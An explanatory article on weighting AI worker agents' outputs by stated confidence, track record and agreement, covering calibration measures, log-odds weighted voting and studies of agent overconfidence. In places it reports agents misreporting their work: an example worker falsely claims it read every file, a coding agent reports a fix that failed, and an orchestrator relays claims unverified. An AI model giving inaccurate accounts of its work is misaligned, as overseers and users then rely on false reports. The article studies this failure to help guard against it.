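# Weighting the outputs of AI agents by confidence and track record

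## The problem of deciding how much to trust each worker's report

An *orchestrator* is an AI model that hands parts of a job to other model instances, called *workers* or subagents, and uses the results. It has to decide how much to trust each worker's output. Weighting the outputs means giving each one a number that determines how much it counts in what the orchestrator does next. The number should reflect how likely the output is to be right, but that likelihood is rarely available, so the orchestrator has to estimate it from indirect signs.

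*Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses of several agents at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the orchestrator is the main agent, which writes code while workers search a large codebase in the background. Each worker has its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and returns only distilled findings. This keeps the orchestrator's window clear for the main task, but the orchestrator usually reads only a summary of the workers' work.

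*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal proofs are a special case because a computer program can check every line, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls such delegation "trustless" and contrasts it with open-ended research, where checking takes substantial resources and whoever hands out the work must either supervise the workers closely or pick ones that deserve trust.

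### A release check that goes wrong

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test scenario in which a payments company wants a go or no-go decision on a new software release. The scenario has 221 files, about 11,500 lines of code and four planted defects. One defect is in a batch endpoint, which lets an outside program send a single request covering many accounts. The code checks the caller's permission only for the first account on the list.

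Suppose an orchestrator assigns one worker each to check authorization, data handling, test coverage and configuration. The authorization worker reads the single-account endpoints, finds proper checks there, and only skims the opening lines of the batch endpoint. It reports that it has read every file, that all endpoints authorize correctly, and that it is 95% confident. The other three report no blocking problems, with about 70% confidence and some caveats. The orchestrator recommends release in its one-page brief. But the batch endpoint checks only the first account in a request, so once the code is released, a customer who lists their own account first can reach every account listed after it.

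The orchestrator combined the four reports correctly, but one of them was false, and it had the highest confidence. The error can also affect later work. A worker that drafts the security documentation will describe batch requests as safe, and one that picks areas for a deeper audit will skip authorization.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked a coding agent to repair a database that was failing because tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code was discarding all its database commands because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by running the program, but an orchestrator that accepted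 the report without checking it would have gone on to the next step.

Some orchestrators may well relay other agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another Claude model, which noted internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can do this when it orchestrates other agents.

A report like the authorization worker's makes one claim about the code (the endpoints are safe) and another about the work (the worker read every file). A worker can honestly report an unfinished job, or reach the right conclusion but misdescribe how it got there. Smyth and colleagues count a response as *overclaiming* when it asserts an action that the agent's own records contradict, whether or not the conclusion is correct. The probabilities below concern only whether the answer is right or the subtask succeeded.

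### What a weight is for

A weight can serve three different decisions, and what makes a good weight depends on which one the orchestrator faces.

A system of AI agents may produce several answers to the same subtask and need to choose one. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a failed production system with three candidate causes: a memory leak, a race condition (two processes interfering with each other through bad timing) and a change in an outside service. Suppose five workers investigate, and three blame the race condition while two blame the leak. A *majority vote* picks the answer that the most workers gave, here the race condition. With more than two candidates, the term usually includes a winner with less than half the votes. A weighted vote instead adds up the *reliability weights* behind each answer. If the two workers who blame the leak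 have a weight of 2 each and the other three have a weight of 1 each, the leak wins by 4 to 3. Doubling every weight would not change the winner, because only the ratios between weights matter. For two options and independent errors, an exact formula gives the best weights based on each worker's odds of being right.

More often the orchestrator has a single report and nothing to compare it with, as in the release check. It can accept the report or spend effort checking it, so the absolute probability of error matters. Suppose a check always catches an error, and letting a wrong report through is five times as bad as doing a check. Accepting the report unchecked is then better only when the chance of error is below one in five. This threshold falls as errors become more harmful. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database,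 than over drafting an email. A check is also only as good as its criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to judge whether the output is good will rubber-stamp it.

The orchestrator must still decide which agent to ask next, or whether to stop. Papamarkou and colleagues propose that it keep a running probability for the outcome of interest, such as a piece of code passing all its tests, and update it after each message. Suppose that probability is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a safety checker then approves the code. The checker approves 90% of code that passes and 45% of code that fails. Approval is twice as likely for code that passes, so the odds double to 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75%. If the checker has a poor track record, the orchestrator can shrink that factor of 2 by raising it to a power below one, which serves as the checker's reliability weight. A power of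 0.5 reduces the factor to about 1.4 and gives a probability of 68%. With a power of zero, the verdict has no effect and the probability stays at 60%.

In this scheme, another query is justified only when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the query's cost. So even a highly reliable worker is not worth asking if no reply it could give would change the orchestrator's next step.

### What the orchestrator has to go on

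The easiest signal to obtain is *stated confidence*, the probability a worker reports that its own output is right. It is specific to the item in question, but the worker is assessing itself, and agents tend to be overconfident. Stated confidence also differs from the probabilities a language model assigns to each next token. As Papamarkou and colleagues point out, a model can assign a probability near 1 to its next word while the answer the orchestrator needs remains very uncertain.

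A *track record* is the stored outcomes of a worker's past subtasks. Building one requires *correctness feedback*, which is later information from tests, checks or an answer key about whether an output was right. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that depends on the task. A worker with a good reputation can still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task. They also note that an agent can inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, so a success rate means little without knowing what the tasks were.

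The third signal is agreement with other workers, which is available only if the orchestrator gave the same subtask to more than one of them. In the release check it did not. The value of agreement depends on how independent the workers are. Copies of one model with the same prompt and search tool may make the same mistake for the same reason. Papamarkou and colleagues warn that an orchestrator that treats such messages as independent evidence will be overconfident.

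These signals become available at different times. Before work starts, the orchestrator has only each worker's track record, unless it asks the worker for a forecast. The track record is therefore the natural basis for choosing whom to ask. Stated confidence comes with the first report, and agreement can be measured only after a second report.

The alternative to weighting is *uniform trust*, which treats every worker's output alike. It accepts a single report at face value and settles several answers to the same subtask by majority vote. Uniform trust is the baseline that any weighting scheme has to beat. It needs no history or tuning, and it can be reasonable. If the workers are identical copies on similar subtasks, their track records give little reason to favor one over another.

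### Calibration and discrimination

A worker's confidence figures can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a worker is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it calls 80% likely to be right will be right. *Discrimination* is how well the figures rank right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the figures are overall.

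Three invented workers show how far apart these can be. Each completes ten subtasks and gets six right.

- Worker A reports 90% confidence every time.
- Worker B reports 60% every time.
- Worker C reports 95% on the six it gets right and 85% on the four it gets wrong.

B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help find the four bad outputs. C is badly calibrated because its "85%" outputs are never right, though anyone who knew how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy could separate its good outputs from its bad ones without error. A is poorly calibrated, and its stated confidence is also a poor guide to which outputs are bad.

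With the costs given earlier, accepting a report makes sense only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. An orchestrator that takes the reported confidence figures literally accepts everything from A and C, letting through four errors from each, and checks everything from B. It also chooses badly between conflicting answers. When B and C disagree and C has reported 85%, the orchestrator picks C's answer, which is certain to be wrong, over the answer from B, who is right six times in ten.

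Tomašev and colleagues use *trust calibration* for a related idea, the match between the trust placed in a worker and that worker's true capabilities. An orchestrator can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated worker such as A by reading A's "90%" as 60%, which is an example of *corrected confidence*.

### Three measures

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. Outputs are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its outputs that were right, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. All of A's outputs fall in one bin, with a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so its ECE is 0.30. C's outputs fall in two bins, one of six outputs with a gap of 0.05 and one of four with a gap of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

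The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of C's outputs go into one wide bin from 80% to 100%, the average confidence is 0.91 and the gap is 0.31, so C looks better even though its outputs are the same. Small samples also distort the result. If a worker reports 60% confidence and its true success rate is 60%, it will get exactly six out of ten right only about a quarter of the time (assuming independent subtasks), so ten outputs will usually show some calibration error by chance alone.

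The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better. A's six right outputs each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and its four wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. A would have scored better, at 0.25, by reporting 50% on everything. The score rewards honest reporting because, if the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score from stating *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

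The Brier score reflects calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the work. A worker that reports 95% confidence on every easy subtask and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, even though its reports don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing Brier scores between workers is therefore fair only on similar subtasks.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a worker states confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% for its right outputs, and 70% and 50% for its wrong ones. The right output has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better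 than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

| Worker | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% always | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

C has the worst calibration error in the table, but its confidence figures are the most useful. With enough feedback on which answers were correct, an orchestrator could learn that C is almost always right when it reports 95% and almost always wrong when it reports 85%. Adjusting C's figures accordingly would bring its Brier score close to zero. The same adjustment would change A's 90% to 60% and its score to 0.24, the same as B's. Further relabeling can't improve A's score, because A reports 90% whether its work is right or wrong.

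## The best weights when each worker's reliability is known

The problem is easiest to analyze when the orchestrator knows how often each worker is right. No real orchestrator knows this exactly, but this case has an exact solution, which gives the form good weights should take and an upper limit on how much weighting can improve on a majority vote.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely before any worker reports. A worker with accuracy *p* then reports A. The chance of this report was *p* if A is right and 1 − *p* if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds of A by the ratio of these chances, *p*/(1 − *p*). A worker who is right 80% of the time therefore multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

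If the workers' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another, each additional report multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), its *log-odds weight*, to the total for its answer. The answer with the larger total is more probable. The figures below use natural logarithms, but the choice of base doesn't affect which answer wins.

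This result is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, who had human committees in mind, such as a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate that the weighted vote is right at least as often as any other rule for turning votes into a decision if errors are independent, both answers are equally likely at the start and the accuracies are known. This is because any set of votes divides the workers into two camps, one of which is right, and the weighted vote picks the camp that is more likely to be right in every possible division.

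Shapley and Grofman published the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and added that engineers and computer scientists already knew the mathematics. They cite a 1961 thesis on making digital systems reliable through redundant parts.

A worker's weight depends only on its own accuracy. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, call this counterintuitive, since one might expect an expert to deserve less weight among other experts. An orchestrator can therefore store one weight per worker for a given kind of subtask and reuse it in any team. How often that weight changes the outcome depends on who else is voting.

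Two of the conditions are easy to relax. If the answers are not equally likely at the start, the sum gains a term for the starting odds. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives this version for language models acting as judges. Suppose one release in ten has a blocking defect, and a worker with 90% accuracy reports one. The starting odds of a defect are 1 to 9 and the report multiplies them by 9, so the probability of a defect is only 50%.

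The formula also assumes that a worker is equally accurate whichever answer is right. The safety checker described earlier does not meet this assumption. It rejects 10% of passing code and 55% of failing code, so a rejection divides the odds that the code passes by 5.5, while an approval only doubles them. Such a worker needs a separate weight for each verdict.

### Two teams of three

For example, an orchestrator might have three workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The strong worker reports that a release is safe, and the other two report that it isn't. The strong worker's report multiplies the odds of "safe" by 9, and each of the others divides them by 1.5. That leaves odds of 9/2.25 = 4, or a probability of 80%, so the orchestrator should side with the strong worker. The strong worker's weight is 2.20, which is more than the other two workers' weights of 0.41 each combined.

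A majority vote instead follows the other two workers when they both disagree with the strong one. This happens in 18% of cases: 14.4% where the strong worker is right and 3.6% where the other two are. In all other cases the majority agrees with the strong worker, so it is right 90 − 14.4 + 3.6 = 79.2% of the time. Adding two workers and counting all votes equally therefore lowers accuracy by almost 11 points compared with using the best worker alone.

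Using the accuracies themselves as weights doesn't help. The two weaker workers' weights add up to 1.2, which beats 0.9, so the orchestrator makes the same mistake as the majority. In a team of three workers who all do better than a coin flip, this method can never overturn a majority, because two numbers above 0.5 always add up to more than 1, the highest possible accuracy. An accuracy of 0.9 is only 50% higher than 0.6, but as evidence it gives odds of 9 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1.

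Now suppose the accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the strong worker again disagrees with the other two. Its weight is 1.39, and the other two have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the orchestrator should choose their answer. Overall, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, 2.6 percentage points more than the strong worker. But in this split, the odds in favor of the pair's answer are only 1.36 to 1, a probability of 58%. This is below the 80% threshold used earlier, so the orchestrator should check the answer before acting on it.

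The table adds three teams from Shapley and Grofman.

| Accuracies | Best worker alone | Majority vote | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | 70.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 | 70.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

In the teams of three, the optimal weights are never more accurate than the better of the two simpler methods. This is because, with two options and three workers who are each right more than half the time, the only sensible rules are to follow the best worker or the majority, and the weights determine which. Raising one worker's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 is enough to change which rule is better.

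In the team of five, by contrast, the two strong workers' answer wins when they agree, and the majority of the three weak workers decides when they disagree. This beats both simpler methods. Shapley and Grofman point out that many sets of weights produce the same winners. In this team, any weights work as long as a strong worker counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a weak one. The log-odds weights give a ratio of 5.4. The raw accuracies give exactly 1.5, so when the two strong workers vote against the three weak ones, they tie at 1.8 each.

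### Equal votes, a single decider and negative weights

If all workers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a majority vote is the best possible rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the common practice of asking one model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer.

In the measurements from *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting votes by raw accuracy helped more when the voters differed more in accuracy. The paper compares weighted votes with equal votes in 60 conditions where the votes came from different prompt templates. Weighting gained an average of 4.4 percentage points in the seven conditions where accuracy varied most between templates, and 1.1 in the other 53. When the votes were repeated samples from one prompt, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.8.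 All these figures overstate the benefit of weighting, because the weights came from the same questions used for the test.

Equal votes can also be optimal when accuracies differ, as in two of the teams above. For an odd number of workers who are each right more than half the time, the test is whether the smallest possible majority, made up of the weakest workers, outweighs everyone else. If it does, every other majority does too, so weighting the votes never changes the result.

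Grofman and colleagues mention unpublished work suggesting that optimal weights add little to a majority vote when the team is large. This is plausible given Condorcet's 1785 theorem that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as their number grows. With thirteen such voters, each 80% accurate, the majority is already right more than 99% of the time. An orchestrator that pays for each worker will usually have far fewer than thirteen.

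At the other extreme, one worker should decide alone when its weight exceeds the sum of all the others' weights. With two options, this means its odds of being right exceed the product of the others' odds. For example, a worker with 90% accuracy has odds of 9. Five workers with 60% accuracy have combined odds of 1.5⁵ = 7.6, so they can't overrule it even when they all agree. A sixth such worker would raise the combined odds to 11.4, which is enough to overrule it if all six agree.

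Six such workers still can't replace the strong one, because they seldom all agree. It takes about 40 of them, deciding by majority, to be right 90% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich measure a team's strength by Φ, the sum of (*p* − ½) log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over its members, where *p* is each member's accuracy. They prove that the optimal vote is wrong with probability at most *e* to the power −Φ/2. This bound is loose for small teams. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 it allows an error rate of 62%, when the true rate is 10%. But Φ does show how much each worker adds to the team's strength, with a worker at 0.9 contributing 0.88 and a worker at 0.6 only 0.04.

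A worker with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero, and below that the weight turns negative. If a worker is right only 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its "yes" is as strong evidence for "no" as a "no" from a worker with 70% accuracy. Ai and colleagues suggest leaving out workers who do worse than guessing. This throws away information in theory, but it is safer when the orchestrator isn't sure that the worker is that bad, because a mistaken negative weight would count good evidence against the right answer.

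### More than two options

Suppose there are more than two options, *K* in all, and a worker's mistakes fall evenly on the *K* − 1 wrong ones. The worker names the right answer with probability *p* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1). The weight becomes the log of the ratio of these two probabilities, log(*p*(*K* − 1)/(1 − *p*)).

Ai and colleagues prove that this weighting is optimal among all rules for combining the answers, if the accuracies are known and the errors are independent given the right answer. In *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles* (2012), Kuncheva and Rodríguez had already derived the same weights for combining conventional machine-learning classifiers.

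| Accuracy | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 3.58 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.69 | 6.79 |

A worker that is no more accurate than a random guess, 1/*K*, gets a weight of zero, so a worker can be wrong most of the time and still deserve a positive weight. With four options, a worker that is right 40% of the time gives each wrong answer 20% of the time. Its vote doubles the odds of its answer against any one of the others, so its weight is log 2 ≈ 0.69. An orchestrator that used the two-option formula would give this worker a negative weight and count its vote against the answer it supports.

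In the earlier vote on three possible causes of a production failure, two workers with a weight of 2 voted for the memory leak and outvoted three workers with a weight of 1, who voted for the race condition. Those weights are right if the first two workers are correct two-thirds of the time and the other three half the time, because the formula then gives log 4 and log 2, and log 4 is twice log 2. The leak's score is 4 × 4 = 16, the race condition's is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the third cause, with no votes, has a score of 1. The leak is the most likely cause, with a probability of 16/(16 + 8 + 1), or 64%.

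Agreement between workers is also stronger evidence when there are more options. Each worker's weight equals the two-option weight plus log(*K* − 1), which is the same for every worker. As *K* grows, this shared term makes up more of each weight, so the optimal rule comes closer to counting votes. With two options, a worker at 0.9 counts 5.4 times as much as one at 0.6, but with ten options only 1.7 times as much. In the team of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong worker still outweighs the other two with four options, and five options produce an exact tie. With six, the two weaker workers should win if they agree, because two workers who err independently would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of five.

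This depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options at random before combining the answers, so that each worker's mistakes are spread evenly over positions A to D. But a tempting wrong answer is still tempting wherever it appears, and when several workers are drawn to it, their errors are not independent.

An orchestrator could instead record, for each correct answer, how often each worker gives each possible answer. Kuncheva and Rodríguez show that a rule based on this table is optimal even if some mistakes are more common than others, though the workers' errors must still be independent. For five workers and four options, the rule requires estimating 84 quantities, compared with nine when each worker has a single accuracy (both counts include the starting probabilities of the four answers). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing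 Model* (2026) also drops the independence assumption by counting how often each answer was right after each full pattern of votes, but 13 models answering yes-or-no questions can produce 8,192 patterns.

Many subtasks, such as writing a function or explaining a bug, have no fixed list of answers, so *K* is undefined. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) sets *K* to the number of different answers the models gave, so the part of the weight shared by all workers changes from question to question while the part that depends on the worker stays fixed. Ai and colleagues leave the best weights for open-ended questions as an open problem.

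### How much the best weights gain

Ai and colleagues tested their rule on simulated workers that met all its assumptions. Four workers with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 answered 10,000 questions, and the number of options varied from two to ten. The optimal rule used the true accuracies, and the majority vote broke ties at random.

| Options | Majority vote | Best worker | Optimal weights |
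|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 94.2% | 90.3% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 94.9% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 90.1% | 96.8% |

With two options, the optimal weights beat majority vote by more than six points but beat the best worker by only about one. If the best worker was known, the orchestrator could have called only that worker and made three-quarters fewer calls.

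The gain is small because the other three workers should overrule the best one only when all three agree against it. The best worker has odds of 9, and the others have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4, whose product is 14. All three agree against the best worker on 5.5% of questions, and they are right on 61% of those. Following them gains 3.4 points where they are right and loses 2.2 where they are wrong, so the expected gain is 1.2 points.

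This rule is equivalent to a majority vote in which the best worker breaks ties. With four voters and two options, about 21% of questions end in a two-two tie. The majority vote in the simulation settled these ties at random, which is the only reason it did worse than the optimal weights. To get the full benefit of optimal weights in this team, the orchestrator only needs to know which worker is best, not how accurate each worker is.

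With more options, the comparison reverses. At ten options, the optimal weights beat the best worker by almost seven points but the majority by only 1.3, so most of the gain comes from asking several workers rather than from weighting their votes. The improvement with more options arises only because the simulated workers make independent, evenly spread mistakes, which seldom coincide when there are many wrong answers.

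## How well agents judge their own success

The optimal weights depend on each agent's chance of being right, and the easiest way to estimate that chance is to ask the agent. Agents will give a probability for almost any subtask. In tests so far, these probabilities have usually been far too high, and using them to rank good work above bad has often worked only slightly better than chance. Ordinary training encourages overconfidence, and a different training reward can partly correct it.

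### Ways to ask and times to ask

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to have the worker end its report with a number from 0 to 100%. The worker can instead use phrases such as "very confident" or "uncertain", but then the orchestrator has to decide what number each phrase stands for, and a scale of three phrases can only sort outputs into three levels.

Other methods don't rely on the worker's own description. If the answer is one of a few fixed options, the orchestrator can read the probability that the model assigns to each option's token. Many deployed systems don't reveal these probabilities, though, and no single token represents an answer such as a code change across four files. The orchestrator can instead run the worker several times and use the share of runs that give the same answer, but this takes several times as much compute. It can also have a separate instance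 of the same model, or a different model, review the output and estimate the chance that it is right.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring confidence in 14 models, using the number a model stated, its agreement over ten runs and its token probabilities. The models had to pick the correct response from pairs in which the other was subtly wrong. GPT-4o picked correctly about half the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.39 with stated numbers, 0.47 with repeated runs and 0.45 with token probabilities. For Mistral-Nemo, a much weaker model, stated numbers did worst, at 0.74, and token probabilities best, at 0.65. All three methods left large errors for both models. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate of the 14, had an error of only 0.12 with stated numbers.

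The orchestrator also has to choose when to ask a worker to estimate its chance of success. A forecast before the work can help the orchestrator decide which agent to assign, or whether to attempt the subtask at all. An estimate during the work could help it stop an attempt that is unlikely to succeed, and one afterwards could help it decide whether to accept the result. Experiments with coding agents mostly haven't found that later estimates are more accurate, even though the worker has more evidence at each stage.

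### A hundred coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at all three moments on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automated tests determined which attempts succeeded. A second instance of the same model, which could never run the tests, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task description and could read the codebase, and afterwards it also saw the finished patch.

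| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

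After attempting the tasks, the three models estimated success rates of 61 to 77%, but their actual rates were 22 to 35%. Gemini had the lowest success rate and the highest estimates, so an orchestrator that compared stated confidence across the three would have favored the least successful model. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

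The paper gives 18 Brier scores, one for each model with each of six ways of producing an estimate. All 18 are worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

Correcting the average estimate would not help much, because the estimates also ranked the attempts poorly. GPT's AUROC of 0.58 after the work means that the failed patch would get a higher estimate than the working one in about 42 of 100 pairs. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance.

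For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the attempts slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though they were based on less information. The experiment had only 22 to 35 successes per model, too few to rule out chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 for estimates made before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 for those made afterwards.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing instance put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

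A prediction of success from all three models was also hardly more informative than one from a single model. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models' predictions before starting work matched on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. That is lower than any single model's success rate, presumably because a shared prediction counts as correct only when it holds for all three attempts.

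Confidence fell during the attempts without becoming a better guide to which ones would succeed. The researchers collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. But the averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded, by 46 points, than on those that failed, by 38. An orchestrator that stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have stopped ones that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first two checkpoints and stayed there.

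### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewing instance to look for flaws before giving an estimate. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a library catalog return a new identifier. The change was small and looked sensible, and an ordinary review put its chance of success at 85%. The bug-finding review found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and put the chance at 25%.

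This prompt had the lowest calibration error of the methods tested for all three models. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, because the agent took almost twice as many steps.

When every estimate is too high, any prompt that lowers them will reduce the calibration error, so a lower error doesn't prove that the search for bugs found anything useful. To check for this, the researchers compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

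- For GPT, estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so the prompt only lowered every number.
- For Gemini, they fell by 5 and 18 points.
- For Claude, they fell by 8 and 16 points.

The prompt may therefore have added information for Gemini and Claude, but differences of this size could also arise by chance (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09). For GPT, a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the prompt did, but answering 35% every time would do about as well.

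The bug-finding prompt also reduced the false consensus among the three models. They made the same prediction on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

Switching to a reviewer from another company did not reliably fix overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, every combination of reviewer and patch author was overconfident. GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's, so the models did not consistently favor their own work.

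The researchers also combined the estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower estimate reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT's best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but a calibration error of 0.44. For GPT, the higher estimate is therefore better for ranking outputs, and the lower one is better for comparing each output with a fixed threshold.

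### Larger samples and longer tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested an earlier group of models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a task, after a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake, and then attempted the task separately. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at judging which tasks they were more likely to solve.

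Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and ranking seemed to improve too. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so an orchestrator can't assume that a more capable worker predicts its own success more accurately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test because a model that can reason first may solve a short task before predicting whether it can. The results may therefore understate how well reasoning models can predict their success.

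In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline any offer. The models could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and roughly broke even. At the end, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, despite having been told about their failures.

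The more successful models improved mostly by turning down more work, and only slightly by telling good offers from bad. Each model also acted consistently with the probabilities it stated, accepting offers above some threshold and declining those below it. This suggests that these probabilities have some connection to how a model acts, even when they are too high.

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting. The prompt included the purpose, which was to test the accuracy of their estimates. Only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking their attempts by chance of success at the end than after the first call, and models with a hidden reasoning stage did no better than the others.

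The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence in Claude Opus 4.5's attempts fell sharply. The two tests used different models, tasks and questions. In the Sonnet test, the agent doing the work rated its own chances. The Opus estimates came from a prompt to evaluate an agent's progress, which mentioned signs of confusion. The wording may have influenced the direction of the estimates as much as the work did.

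### Stated confidence and internal confidence

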